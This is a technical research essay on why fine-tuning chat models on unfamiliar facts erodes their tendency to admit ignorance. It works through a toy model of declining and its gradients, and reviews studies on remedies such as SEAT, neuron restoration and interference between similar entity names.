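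The idea of a shared change rests mainly on the "blind guess" that Kang and colleagues found models reusing on unfamiliar questions. It is also plausible because memorising the delivery address in one invented contract doesn't help a model with the next contract, while every example trains the same switch from declining to answering. One pass through PISTOL trains that switch 400 times, once for each question. A shared change would also explain how a model could stop declining long before it learned the facts, since Gekhman and colleagues found that models learn new facts slowly.

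Shen and colleagues' remedy, SEAT, shows that a shared change is not inevitable. It updates only a small part of the model's parameters. It also copies each training question, replaces the subject with an invented name, and penalises the model when its reply to the copy differs from the original model's. With this training, Llama3-8B-Instruct reproduced the PISTOL answers almost perfectly (0.995 out of 1), and human judges found that it still admitted ignorance on about 95% of a separate set of questions it should not have been able to answer. A network of this size can therefore store new facts as exceptions and keep its default. If ordinary fine-tuning does change something shared, it must be because training reaches that solution first, even though the network has room for another.

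Shen and colleagues also provide the most direct evidence that the loss carries over. They trained Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on three datasets: PISTOL, invented facts from TOFU (a second synthetic dataset), and news from the first half of 2025. They then asked the questions from the separate set. After full fine-tuning on any of the datasets, neither model gave any answers admitting ignorance. With LoRA, which takes less compute and was used in the Farrell example, between 0% and 15% of answers admitted ignorance.

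These results show that abstention falls sharply well beyond the training entities, but they do not show that unfamiliarity caused the drop. All three datasets consist of facts the models did not know, and all train the model to answer every time. A model trained on familiar facts in the same format would be a useful control. Becker and colleagues made this kind of comparison, but only with a base model.

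The carry-over might also be uneven. When Cheang and colleagues trained a model to decline, the behavior generalized to only some kinds of question, and training a model to answer could generalize just as selectively.

### A toy model of declining

A small calculation helps to separate several faults that would look alike from outside. The model below is an illustration with invented numbers, and nobody has fitted it to a real network. It gives each question a score for declining:

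A = b − w·k

Here b is the strength of the default, k is the level of the known-entity signal, and w is how strongly the signal inhibits declining. The score determines the probability of declining:

P(decline) = 1 / (1 + e^(−A))

Let b = 4 and w = 6. Suppose k = 0.5 for an entity that the model recognises but cannot answer the question about. The score is then A = 4 − 6 × 0.5 = 1, and the model declines 73% of the time. For a known entity, with k = 1, the score is −2 and the model declines 12% of the time. For an unfamiliar entity, with k = 0.1, the score is 3.4 and the model declines 97% of the time.

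Fine-tuning could make this model answer too readily by changing any of the three quantities:

| Change | Known entity | Merely familiar entity | Stranger |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | 73% | 97% |
| Default b falls from 4 to 2.5 | 3% | 38% | 87% |
| Inhibition w rises from 6 to 9 | 1% | 38% | 96% |
| Signal k rises by 0.3 for the two unknown cases | 12% | 31% | 83% |

In each case, the model now usually answers questions about merely familiar entities when it should decline. Only the rise in k miscalibrates the signal. A reading of 0.8 used to mean that the model very probably had the answer, but now a familiar name is enough to produce it. When b falls or w rises, the signal carries the same information as before, but the model uses it differently.

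The change in w matches the wording of the hypothesis most closely, because it makes familiarity enough to switch off the default of declining and has almost no effect on unfamiliar entities. A fall in b reduces declining more generally, with a strong effect in the middle of the range, where the model was closest to an even chance of answering or declining.

Fine-tuning could also leave all three quantities unchanged and strengthen a route to an answer that bypasses the signal. Haiku's pathway from sports features to the name of a sport already worked this way. *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction* describes a similar shortcut, in which a model asked for someone's occupation can reply "actor" because the word is associated with occupations in general, without using anything it has stored about the person. The paper argues, with a proof for a one-layer network, that fine-tuning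 on little-known facts can strengthen such shortcuts until they override what the model has memorised. Fine-tuning may also lead the model to give learned answers to unrelated questions. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reports that Sun and colleagues found these answers become markedly more probable in unrelated contexts after a model learns new facts.

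Such a bypass can be written as a boost, c, that favours answering whatever the signal:

P(decline) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(A − c)))

With c = 1.5, the rates of declining are 3%, 38% and 87%, the same as when b falls to 2.5. In this model, no set of questions and answers could distinguish the two changes. A rise in k can also be indistinguishable from them. If k rose by 0.25 for every entity, including known ones, every score would fall by 6 × 0.25 = 1.5, and the rates would again be the same.

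Behaviour can still make some explanations less likely. Shen and colleagues' fine-tuned models did not admit ignorance on any test question, though many of the questions presumably involved things unfamiliar to them. For the toy model to decline only 1% of questions about strangers, A has to fall to about −4.6. Lowering the default alone would require b = −4.0, and raising the signal alone would require k = 1.43, well above the level for a known entity. Strengthening the inhibition alone would require w = 86, about 14 times its original value, because a strong connection has little effect when the signal is close to zero.

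The idea that familiarity has become enough to stop the models from declining doesn't easily explain a collapse this complete, because they also answered questions about unfamiliar people. The models may have lost their default of declining, or a bypass may have outweighed it. The narrower fault that the hypothesis describes could still appear early in training or with lighter training, before the models stop declining altogether, but an experiment that measures only the end state would miss it.

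### What the gradients show

Calculus gives the direction in which training pushes each quantity. Suppose an example has an ordinary answer as its target, and consider only the choice between answering and declining. The loss is

L = −log P(answer) = log(1 + e^A)

Its derivative with respect to A is e^A / (1 + e^A), which is just P(decline). Writing p for that probability and applying the chain rule gives

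∂L/∂b = p

∂L/∂w = −p·k

∂L/∂k = −p·w

Training moves each quantity against its gradient, so b falls while w and k rise. All three changes make the model more likely to answer. The table gives the size of each push in the original toy model, before multiplying by the learning rate:

| Training example about | P(decline) | Push on b | Push on w | Push on k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A known entity | 0.12 | −0.12 | +0.12 | +0.72 |
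| A merely familiar entity | 0.73 | −0.73 | +0.37 | +4.39 |
| A stranger | 0.97 | −0.97 | +0.10 | +5.81 |

The objection to the third premise is correct that familiar examples also weaken the default, but unfamiliar ones weaken it six to eight times as strongly. This effect is proportional to p, so it shrinks as the model stops declining, and early examples should weaken the default the most.

The type of unfamiliar fact affects w, the strength of the inhibition, more than it affects b, the default tendency to decline. Each example changes w in proportion to the known-entity signal, so an example about a merely familiar entity strengthens the inhibition almost four times as much as one about an unfamiliar entity. Training on new facts about familiar people should therefore produce the specific fault in the hypothesis more readily than training on invented companies, which mostly lowers the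 default.

The last column does not prove that the signal changes most, because k is an activity that many weights produce together, not a parameter that training can adjust directly. How far k moves depends on how it responds to each of those weights. Its units are also arbitrary. If we measured the signal on a scale from 0 to 0.1 and made w ten times larger to compensate, the model would decline exactly as often, but the push on k would be ten times larger and the push on w ten times smaller. Optimisers such as Adam also rescale each parameter's gradient, so a larger gradient does not always mean a larger change. The boost c receives a push of size p, the same as b, so the gradients give no reason to expect a weaker default rather than a bypass.

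The spread of a change to other entities depends on where it happens. A lower b affects every question at once. To see what happens to k, suppose the network computes it as a dot product, k = v·x, where x is the vector at the end of the name and v is a set of weights. One training step on an entity with vector x changes the signal for another entity, with vector x′, by

Δk′ = η·p·w·(x·x′)

where η is the learning rate. The signal rises for names with similar vectors and hardly changes for names whose vectors are nearly perpendicular. Kaplan and colleagues use the same reasoning to explain how new facts interfere with old ones.

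If this account is right, learning about Wnzatj SAS should raise the signal for Kbyymf SA more than for Kevin Farrell. But Llama3-8B-Instruct made up an answer about Farrell after training only on contracts. This is only weak evidence for a lower default or a bypass, because all names in a chat may be similar enough that a change in the signal spreads widely among them.

The toy model assumes a shared change, so it cannot support that premise. It has only one b and one w for all questions and therefore cannot store an exception for a single contract. A real network has billions of parameters, and the success of SEAT shows that it can store such exceptions.

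### Measurements that would tell the changes apart

An experiment would have to start with a chat model that declines reliably and ask it the same questions before and after fine-tuning. Researchers would measure the known-entity signal at the end of each name and the "can't answer" activity just before the reply. They would then hold the signal at fixed levels in both versions of the model and record how often each declined. Holding it fixed removes any effect of a change in the signal and leaves the effects of b, w and c.

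In the toy model, setting k to 0 and then to 1 is enough. The table gives the log-odds of declining, log(P(decline) / P(answer)), which equal A without a bypass and A − c with one. It uses the same changes as before, with c = 1.5.

| Site of the change | Signal on unknown entities, before anyone fixes it | Log-odds with signal held at 0 | Log-odds with signal held at 1 | "Can't answer" activity with signal held at 0 |
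|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original level | 4 | −2 | Original level |
| Weaker default | Original level | 2.5 | −3.5 | Lower |
| Stronger inhibition | Original level | 4 | −5 | Original level |
| Raised signal | Higher | 4 | −2 | Original level |
| Bypass | Original level | 2.5 | −3.5 | Original level |

Each site produces a different row of the table. A weaker default and a bypass give the same log-odds and differ only in "can't answer" activity. With a bypass, the features that favour declining would be as active as before, but the model would answer anyway.

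In a real network, fine-tuning might change several of these things together, or change the direction that carries the signal without changing the information in it. A probe trained on the original model would then give misleading readings, so researchers would need to train a second probe on the fine-tuned model and compare the two. They would also need to do more than hold the signal fixed at a single token in one layer, since Che and Li's results suggest that other pathways can carry much of the effect.

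The experiment should also include copies of the model fine-tuned on familiar facts in the same format, and on new facts about people it already recognises. *MoRFI* (2026) offers a partial template. It compares sparse-autoencoder latents across models trained with different proportions of unknown facts and for different numbers of epochs, looking for latents that change steadily with either. Its interventions targeted factual forgetting. Between 72% and 87% of the facts they recovered matched ones that a model fine-tuned on known facts could give, which suggests that the latents affect access to stored knowledge. Testing the same series of models on questions that the original model declined could show whether the known-entity signal rises with the share of unfamiliar facts.

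## Is the signal damaged, or only its effect on the answer?

Two groups have studied the internal activity of chat models that declined to answer less often, or stopped declining entirely, after fine-tuning. Shen and colleagues think fine-tuning displaces the activity that separates questions a model can answer from questions it can't. Shi and colleagues think this activity survives but the model stops acting on it. The known-entity hypothesis is between these two explanations, since the signal would still exist but would too easily switch off the model's default of declining to answer.

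### Chat models that stopped admitting ignorance

Shen and colleagues measured abstention with 187 questions that GPT-4 wrote about made-up things, such as the lifespan of a mythical creature from "RYFUNOP". Twenty people judged the replies. A reply counted only if it clearly admitted ignorance and referred to what the question was about, so a bare "I don't know" scored zero. A simple search for stock phrases also found no abstention after full fine-tuning, so the strict standard does not explain the collapse in abstention.

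The table gives the share of replies that the judges accepted. Experience replay is an older method that mixes examples of declining unfamiliar questions into the training data.

| Model | Training data | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | Experience replay | SEAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | PISTOL | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.806 | 0.954 |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | TOFU | 0.000 | 0.127 | 0.487 | 0.977 |
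| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 2025 news | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.654 | 0.977 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | PISTOL | 0.000 | 0.047 | 0.639 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | TOFU | 0.000 | 0.152 | 0.733 | 0.994 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 2025 news | 0.000 | 0.058 | 0.780 | 1.000 |

The researchers then compared the internal activity of Llama3-8B-Instruct before and after training on PISTOL. They projected the final layer's vector at the last token of each question onto principal components, the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, computed here from the 187 made-up questions. In the original model, the vectors for well-known facts, such as who wrote *Romeo and Juliet*, were separate from those for the invented contracts in PISTOL and the invented authors in TOFU. After full fine-tuning on PISTOL, all three groups overlapped, although the model had not been trained on the TOFU authors. LoRA also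 reduced the separation, while SEAT largely preserved it.

### What the drift bound implies

Shen and colleagues connect this movement to the loss of abstention with an inequality. Let S be a smooth measure, from 0 to 1, of how strongly the model's scores for the next token favour declining, and let EA be its average over questions the model should decline. Then

|EA(θ) − EA(θ₀)| ≤ L · ‖W‖ · average of ‖h_θ(Q) − h_θ₀(Q)‖

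Here θ₀ and θ are the parameters before and after fine-tuning, h(Q) is the final vector for question Q, and W is the matrix that turns this vector into scores. If h(Q) moves a distance D, the scores move by at most ‖W‖D, where ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. L limits how fast S changes with the scores, so S changes by at most L‖W‖D.

Suppose L‖W‖ is 0.1, an invented value. If the vectors move by 2 on average, EA can fall by at most 0.2. For EA to fall from 1 to 0, they must move by at least 10 on average. A large loss of abstention therefore requires drift, but even a drift of 10 may not reduce abstention at all, because the vectors could move in a direction that doesn't affect the choice between answering and declining.

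The bound also holds whatever causes the loss. The final vector determines the scores, so a model that starts answering will normally have a different final vector, even if earlier layers still mark the entity as unknown. Drift in the final layer therefore cannot show whether the signal is damaged or just no longer affects the answer. The derivation assumes that W stays fixed, but full fine-tuning can change W too, which could alter the replies without any drift in h.

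### How SEAT keeps the default

SEAT, which stands for Sparse Entity-Aware Tuning, limits drift by freezing most of the parameters:

θ ← θ − η · m ⊙ ∇L

The mask m is 1 for trainable parameters and 0 for frozen ones, ⊙ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry, and η is the learning rate. The researchers chose the mask at random and found that freezing 80% of the parameters worked best.

They prove that masking cannot raise the upper bound on how far one step moves the activations if the learning rate stays the same. In the experiments, however, they doubled the learning rate for Llama and tripled it for Qwen. A random fifth of a gradient's entries has about √0.2, or 0.45, of the gradient's length, so a masked step at triple the rate would be about 1.3 times as long as an unmasked one. Their measurements are better evidence than the proof. In Llama, vectors for unseen questions moved less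 when more parameters were frozen. These vectors hardly moved along a direction associated with abstention, while those for the training questions still moved a good deal along it.

SEAT's other part, the penalty on training questions copied with an invented name, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the next-token probabilities of the original and fine-tuned models:

KL = Σ p_original log(p_original / p_new)

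In a simplified example, the original model declines a copied question with probability 0.97 and answers with probability 0.03. If the new model declines with probability 0.10 and answers with probability 0.90, the penalty is 0.97 ln(0.97/0.10) + 0.03 ln(0.03/0.90), or about 2.1. The penalty is zero if the two models' probabilities match. Since the copy differs from the training question only in the name, the new model can do well on both only if its reply depends on the name.

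With Llama and PISTOL, the model still abstained on 63.0% of the made-up questions when trained with the penalty alone, and on 80.6% when trained with freezing alone. The penalty seems to matter most for questions that resemble the training data. When asked for the delivery address in the contract between Kbyymf SA and Fcgqkv Ltd, the model trained with freezing alone gave a street in Brussels, while the model trained with both freezing and the penalty replied that it had no information about the contract.

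SEAT also worked when the researchers trained on one invented dataset and tested on the other, with scores from 0.91 to 0.96. The models still recalled about 99% of well-known facts, so they were not simply declining everything. The tests favour SEAT somewhat, because the random names in its penalty resemble those in the test questions. A model trained with SEAT did decline the question about Kevin Farrell, but that is only one example.

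This success does not show whether ordinary fine-tuning damages the signal itself or only its effect on the reply. The penalty compares the models' outputs, so it would help preserve abstention in either case.

### Probes that still work after fine-tuning

Shi and colleagues tested more directly whether the internal distinction survives. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on HotpotQA, then used a logistic regression probe at each layer to separate answerable from unanswerable questions in FalseQA. On the fine-tuned model, AUROCs were high throughout the network, both for probes trained on that model and for probes trained on the original model and applied unchanged. The original model's probes could succeed only if the distinction still lay along much the same direction, whereas new probes might have found a different pattern. They found this with both full fine-tuning and LoRA.

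They also retrained the fine-tuned model on data that included "I don't know" answers, using the relabelling idea from R-Tuning. Its "honesty", their term for recognising and admitting the limits of its knowledge, recovered within 60 gradient steps. They argue that it would be unlikely to recover so quickly if the model had lost the underlying awareness.

Their scores suggest that the model mostly became more willing to decline in general. One score is F1, which combines the share of declined questions that were unanswerable (P) with the share of unanswerable questions that the model declined (R):

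F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

On a test with equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, a model that declines everything has an F1 of 67%. Shi and colleagues also report Δ, the rate of declining unanswerable questions minus the rate for answerable ones. For a balanced test, the two scores determine R:

R = F1 · (1 − Δ) / (2(1 − F1))

Becker and colleagues say the three tests below pair answerable with unanswerable questions, so each test should have roughly equal numbers of both. The table gives the implied rates at which the model fine-tuned on HotpotQA declines to answer. The last two columns show the rates after full retraining on "I don't know" data and after neuron restoration, the repair Shi and colleagues propose.

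| Test | Questions | Fine-tuned | Retrained | Neurons restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FalseQA | Unanswerable | 50% | 86% | 89% |
| FalseQA | Answerable | 26% | 65% | 71% |
| NEC | Unanswerable | 24% | 98% | 82% |
| NEC | Answerable | 10% | 89% | 46% |
| RefuNQ | Unanswerable | 20% | 83% | 79% |
| RefuNQ | Answerable | 3% | 51% | 41% |

On FalseQA, retraining raised the log-odds of declining by about 1.9 for unanswerable questions and 1.7 for answerable ones. In the toy model of declining, a nearly equal rise corresponds to a stronger default and little change in the signal. The fine-tuned model had also declined unanswerable questions about twice as often as answerable ones, so it had kept some ability to tell them apart. Both results fit Shi and colleagues' view that the distinction survived. But the retrained model declined 65% of ordinary questions, so it was still poor at choosing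 when to decline.

### Restoring selected neurons

The repair, Honesty-Critical Neurons Restoration (HCNR), returns some of the fine-tuned model's weights to their earlier values. Shi and colleagues treat each row of a weight matrix as a neuron. They estimate its importance for a task from the average squared gradient of the loss with respect to its weights, using 128 examples that test honesty and 128 from the task the model was fine-tuned for. They then give each neuron a priority:

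r = s_honesty · log(s_honesty / s_task)

For instance, a neuron with importance 4 for honesty and 1 for the task has a priority of 4 ln(4/1), or about 5.5. A neuron with importance 6 for honesty and 5 for the task has a priority of only 6 ln(6/5), or about 1.1, because restoring it could harm the task.

HCNR selects the highest-priority half of the neurons in each matrix, then keeps only those in the 40% of matrices where fine-tuning changed the selected neurons most. It restores 20% of the parameters (0.5 × 0.4). A layer's output can still differ from the original because the restored neurons are now combined with fine-tuned ones. HCNR measures this difference on the honesty examples and uses its second derivatives to calculate a correction to the restored weights, without further training.

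For the model fine-tuned on HotpotQA, the repair raised average F1 across five tests of honesty from 52.0% to 72.8% and average Δ from 31.1 to 42.6 percentage points. Accuracy on HotpotQA fell only slightly, from 30.65% to 30.30%. For the model fine-tuned on medical exam questions, the repair raised F1 from 57.2% to 73.0% and Δ from 34.6 to 46.2 points. The repair took about four minutes on one graphics processor, less than half the time needed for retraining. On FalseQA, however, the HotpotQA model's Δ fell from 23.3 to 17.6 points, although its F1 rose.

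The results also give limited support to the claim that these particular neurons control the expression of honesty. When the researchers restored randomly chosen neurons and kept the correction step, they still got about half of the average gain in Δ on both datasets. Successful restoration also doesn't show what the neurons do, because returning weights to their original values could repair the signal, the connection from the signal to the reply, or both.

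### Whether the two findings conflict

A probe might still separate known from unknown questions despite the overlap that Shen and colleagues found. Llama's vectors have 4,096 dimensions, and a two-dimensional plot shows only a small part of their variation. The plot's axes are principal components computed from made-up questions alone, so they capture how those questions differ from one another, which may not be how known and unknown questions differ. The two groups could overlap completely in the plot and still lie far apart along another direction. A probe uses labelled examples to look for such a direction.

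The choice of layer may matter too. The final layer's vector at the last token of the question determines the first token of the reply. If fine-tuning makes the model answer everything, the final-layer vectors for known and unknown questions may become more alike, even if the vectors remain distinct in earlier layers. But Shi and colleagues also found high AUROCs in the last layers, so this cannot be the whole explanation.

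A bigger difference is in the questions. The unanswerable questions in FalseQA assume relations that do not exist, for example by asking how many eggs a tiger lays. A model can recognise both tigers and eggs, so the known-entity signal may be the same for answerable and unanswerable questions. The surviving probes may instead detect that a question makes no sense, so they provide little evidence about whether the model still distinguishes a familiar company from an invented one.

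Shen and colleagues compared familiar with invented entities, but the questions about the two groups also differ in subject and wording. For example, some are about delivery addresses in contracts, and others are about who wrote a famous play. These differences may explain some of the separation in the original model, although wording alone can't explain why the separation disappeared after training.

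The amount of damage also differed between the models. Those in Shen and colleagues' experiments had entirely stopped declining questions they couldn't answer, whereas the model that Shi and colleagues fine-tuned on HotpotQA still declined about half of the false-premise questions. Light damage might leave the signal intact while heavier training destroys it, in which case each group could be right about its own models.

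On balance, the evidence from the transferred probes that an internal distinction survives is stronger than the evidence from the projection that one disappears. However, the probes measured a different distinction from the one in the hypothesis.

### A readable signal can still mislead

Even a probe for known entities would not settle this question, because the model might not act on what the probe detects, as with the models that never declined in Brzezinka's tests. Kazei found something similar for correctness. About 83% of the probe's main result remained after Kazei removed the questions that models had declined, so the probe succeeded mostly by distinguishing right from wrong among the answers the models gave. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, Qwen3-4B answered 83.6% wrongly and declined only 1.6%, while Llama 3.2 3B declined 63%.

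AUROC also measures only how well the signal ranks the questions, so it misses a shift that raises every reading equally. Suppose a known-entity signal is 1.0 and 0.9 for two questions the model can answer, and 0.5 and 0.1 for two it can't. If the model answers only when the signal is above 0.6, it gets all four decisions right. If fine-tuning then raises every reading by 0.25, the question at 0.5 moves to 0.75, and the model answers it wrongly. The order of the readings hasn't changed, so the AUROC is still 1. A probe can therefore transfer perfectly even though the signal has become miscalibrated in the way the hypothesis proposes.

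A model's own judgment of what it can answer does seem to deteriorate. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, asked seven open models whether they could answer each question correctly and compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no":

J = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

After fine-tuning on factual questions, all seven models answered more questions correctly, but in six of them J became worse at predicting which questions they would get right. The AUROC fell most in Qwen2.5-3B, from 0.739 to 0.519, which is close to chance. Some models more often judged that they couldn't answer questions they would have got right, while the larger Qwen models shifted towards overconfidence.

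In a separate test, Fu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA. Its accuracy on held-out questions fell from 67% to 55%, and the AUROC of J fell from 0.688 to 0.519. A judgment can become less accurate because the signal behind it changes, or because the model's knowledge changes while the signal stays the same. J is also an answer, so the model may still have useful information that it doesn't report. The experiment shows that self-assessment can get worse, but not which of these explanations is correct.

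Attention measurements give some evidence against a simple rise in the known-entity signal. In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, researchers taught base models facts about some invented people and left other people unknown. They then fine-tuned copies on questions about each group. When answering, models trained on unknown people attended less to the name than models trained on known people did. Adding a few known examples late in training restored this attention and reduced factual errors.

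Ferrando and colleagues found that steering along the known-entity direction usually strengthens attention to the name. If fine-tuning mainly raised that signal, attention should increase, all else being equal. A decrease fits better with a bypass, in which the model relies on the form of the question to produce an answer. But the experiment used base models that had not been trained to abstain, averaged attention over many layers, and did not measure the entity latents.

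### Following the entity latents through fine-tuning

Neither Shen and colleagues nor Shi and colleagues tracked the known-entity latents, and no published study appears to have done so in a chat model before and after fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts. The closest is *MoRFI*, which fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B for up to 50 epochs on seven mixtures of known and unknown facts, from 0% to 100% unknown. It found 160 to 713 latents in each group whose average activity consistently rose or fell as the share of unknown facts increased.

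These were base models with no abstention training. The researchers recorded activity only in the middle layer, averaged it over nearly all the tokens in an example, and did not check whether the known-entity latents were among those that changed. This averaging could easily hide a change at the end of a name. But Ferrando and colleagues have identified entity latents in two of the same models, so a more targeted comparison looks feasible.

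The missing experiment could start with the chat version of Gemma 2 9B or Llama 3.1 8B. It would need one copy trained on known facts, one on new facts about familiar entities, and one on facts about invented entities. Researchers should save each copy many times during the first few dozen training steps, because abstention may change before the model has learned much.

Researchers would need to report both the level of the entity latents and their AUROC at each stage. They should also check how well the sparse autoencoder still reconstructs the activations, because it was trained on a model that had not undergone this fine-tuning. Poor reconstruction could be mistaken for a lost signal.

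Researchers could test whether the change in the signal causes the model to stop declining by swapping the signal's values between the original and fine-tuned models on the same question. The swap would have to cover several layers and tokens. Suppose the fine-tuned model has stopped declining. If it declines again when given the original model's values, and the original model answers when given the fine-tuned model's values, then the change in the signal explains at least part of the loss. If neither swap changes the response, the fault probably lies in how the model uses the signal, or in a route that bypasses it.

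A second test would be to swap layers between the original and fine-tuned models. In Gemma 2 2B, the entity latents separate known from unknown names almost as well by layer 9 as they do at any layer. Once researchers have found the corresponding layer in the model under study, they could combine the fine-tuned layers up to that point with the original later layers, and the original earlier layers with the fine-tuned later ones. Fine-tuning has probably damaged the use of the signal if the original later layers restore abstention, or the signal itself if the original earlier layers do. Combined models can malfunction because their parts don't fit together, so the researchers should make the same combinations with a copy trained on known facts.

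## A rival explanation: new facts interfere with similar old ones

Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts could also cause wrong answers by interfering with similar facts the model already stores, without changing how the model decides whether to answer. Kaplan and colleagues make the most detailed case for this. It is a strong rival account of factual forgetting, but it explains much less about why a model stops declining to answer.

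### Accuracy falls as the new facts take hold

Their main experiments used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model. They fine-tuned it on 8,000 facts it knew and 8,000 it did not, covering four relations such as the country a place is in. They then tested it on other facts that it had known reliably before fine-tuning. In the first one or two epochs, the model learned the question format, and its accuracy on these old facts reached 93%. As it then learned the unknown facts, accuracy fell to 78%. A copy trained only on known facts stayed at about 96%. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B ended 11 to 12 points below copies trained only on known facts.

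Accuracy fell more on less secure knowledge. On MaybeKnown facts, which the small model had answered correctly under some prompts but not others, it fell from about 64% to 43%. The pattern was different for WeaklyKnown facts, where accuracy started at only 15% to 17%. It dropped to 4% or 5% in the copy trained only on known facts but was still about 14% in the copy trained on the mixture. So training on familiar facts can also make some knowledge harder to retrieve.

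Kaplan and colleagues consider three possible causes of the main loss:

- **Habit.** The model learns to answer whether or not it knows. The damage should then be similar whatever the new entities are called.
- **Capacity.** New facts use up limited room and displace old ones. The damage should then grow with the number of new facts and spread widely.
- **Interference.** New facts disturb old facts with similar internal representations. The damage should then depend on how much the new names resemble the old ones.

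### City-like names and random identifiers

To separate these causes, the researchers invented places, assigned each one a real country, and always asked the same question, "Which country is X located in?" They built some names from pieces of real ones, such as Bergadena from Bergamo and Pasadena, and gave other places random identifiers such as Loc_fcfb46ee. The training sets ranged from a thousand to a million new facts, and the model learned every fact in each set.

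Training on a million facts about city-like names lowered the model's accuracy on real places by 39 points. When the names were identifiers instead, accuracy fell by between 0 and 4 points at every scale. The model evidently had room for a million new facts, which is evidence against limited capacity as the cause. A habit of answering does not explain the difference either, because both training sets reward answering equally. When the researchers replaced the real countries in the answers with invented ones or with identifiers, accuracy still fell by 38 to 41 points for city-like names and about 4 for identifier names, so the loss depended on the names and hardly at all on the answers.

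The researchers also made intermediate names by replacing one or two pieces of a city-like name with pieces of identifiers. Before fine-tuning, they measured how much each kind of name resembled real cities. They then trained on 10,000 facts for each kind of name.

| New names | Cosine similarity to real cities | Probability of "is a city" from a probe | Accuracy lost on old facts |
|---|---|---|---|
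| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 0.29 | 2.1 points |
| City-like, two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 0.50 | 3.8 points |
| City-like, one piece replaced | 0.64 | 0.62 | 7.2 points |
| City-like | 0.71 | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

The loss rises with each step in similarity. The cosine ordering also held in two smaller repetitions, but the probe's ordering appeared in only one of them. These results are good evidence that similarity between names drives forgetting, at least for a single relation in a small model.

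### How Bergadena can move Milan to Greece

Kaplan and colleagues explain the pattern by treating the model's stored facts as one matrix, W. Each subject x has a vector k(x), its key, and each answer y has a vector u(y). The matrix is a sum over the stored facts, and it gives every possible answer a score:

W = Σ u(answer to x) k(x)ᵀ

score of y for x = u(y)ᵀ W k(x)

The model gives the answer with the highest score. One training step on a new subject n with answer a changes the matrix by

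ΔW = η (u(a) − ū) k(n)ᵀ

Here η is the learning rate, and ū is the average of the answer vectors, weighted by the probabilities the model currently gives them for n. The same step changes the scores for an old subject x:

change in score of y for x = η · [u(y) · (u(a) − ū)] · [k(n) · k(x)]

The first bracket depends only on the answers. The second is the overlap between the two subjects, which determines how much of the change reaches the old fact.

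In an example with invented numbers, Italy and Greece are the only answers, and their vectors are perpendicular and of length 1. Milan scores 1.0 for Italy and 0.4 for Greece. The model gives Bergadena an 80% chance of being in Italy and a 20% chance of being in Greece, but the training data place it in Greece. With η = 0.5, one step raises Bergadena's score for Greece by 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and lowers its score for Italy by the same amount. If the overlap with Milan is 0.7, Milan's scores move by 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28, to 0.72 for Italy and 0.68 for Greece.

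The model now gives Bergadena a 36% chance of being in Greece, so the next step is smaller. It changes Milan's scores by 0.5 × 0.64 × 0.7, or about 0.22, lowering Italy to 0.50 and raising Greece to 0.90. After two steps the model gives Bergadena a 51% chance of being in Greece, so it has only just learned the new fact, but it now puts Milan in Greece too. If the new place were an identifier with an overlap of 0.05, Milan would still score 0.96 for Italy and 0.44 for Greece.

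With many new facts, these small pushes add up. Let m be the lead of the correct answer over its nearest competitor, d the number of dimensions, and S the number of new facts times their average squared overlap with the old subject. Forgetting becomes more likely as this ratio falls:

m / (η√(S/d))

The formula explains the greater loss of MaybeKnown facts, since a fact the model gets right only under some prompts presumably has a small lead. It also predicts that damage grows with scale when overlap is high.

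However, the cosines in the table cannot be the overlaps in this formula. For a million identifiers, a typical cosine of 0.45 would make S at least 1,000,000 × 0.45², or about 200,000. For 10,000 city-like names, S could not exceed 10,000 even if every overlap were 1. The formula would then predict more forgetting from the identifiers, but they caused a drop of about 4 points and the names caused a drop of 10.3. Perhaps all the vectors share a large common component that raises every cosine but does not help the model choose between answers. The researchers claim only that the account predicts which conditions cause more forgetting, not how much, and even that prediction depends on measuring overlap correctly.

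### Two remedies that test the diagnosis

If interference reaches old facts through the scores of competing answers, holding those scores steady should prevent it. Kaplan and colleagues did this with self-distillation. They trained the model on known facts for one epoch, froze a copy as a "teacher", and continued training the original on known and unknown facts together. A penalty discouraged the model from departing from the teacher's output probabilities:

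L = L_task + λ · KL(teacher ‖ model)

With λ set to 1, accuracy on old facts ended at 90.8%, about 2 points below its peak, compared with 78.0% after ordinary fine-tuning. The model still learned 93.4% of the new facts, compared with 94.6% under ordinary fine-tuning. Methods that limit changes to the weights instead of the outputs helped much less, leaving accuracy on old facts between 80.4% and 83.4%.

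Forgetting after training on 10,000 city-like names was about 3 points when the researchers applied the penalty to only the 76 tokens to which the teacher gave the highest probabilities at each position, but it stayed at about 10 points when they applied it to 76 random tokens. This fits the interference account well, because the likely tokens include the plausible competitors, such as Greece for Milan, whose scores the new facts disturb.

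They also measured how far the vectors for known places moved, using the last token of the name in a middle layer. Training on city-like names moved the vectors by an average cosine distance of about 0.11, compared with about 0.05 for training on identifiers or on city-like names with self-distillation. But self-distillation penalizes outputs that differ from the teacher's, which would protect old answers from almost any cause of change, including a learned habit. Its success is therefore weaker evidence for interference than the difference between city-like names and identifiers.

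The other remedy was to prevent the model from learning the new facts. When the researchers trained only the attention layers, the model learned 1% of the unknown facts and kept 93.1% accuracy on old ones. When they trained only the feed-forward layers, which process each token's vector separately, it learned 94.1% of the unknown facts and its accuracy on old ones fell to 78.2%. The model thus forgot more when it learned more new facts. The result depends on model size, though. In the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, training all the attention weights still caused forgetting, so the researchers had to restrict training to a single type of attention matrix.

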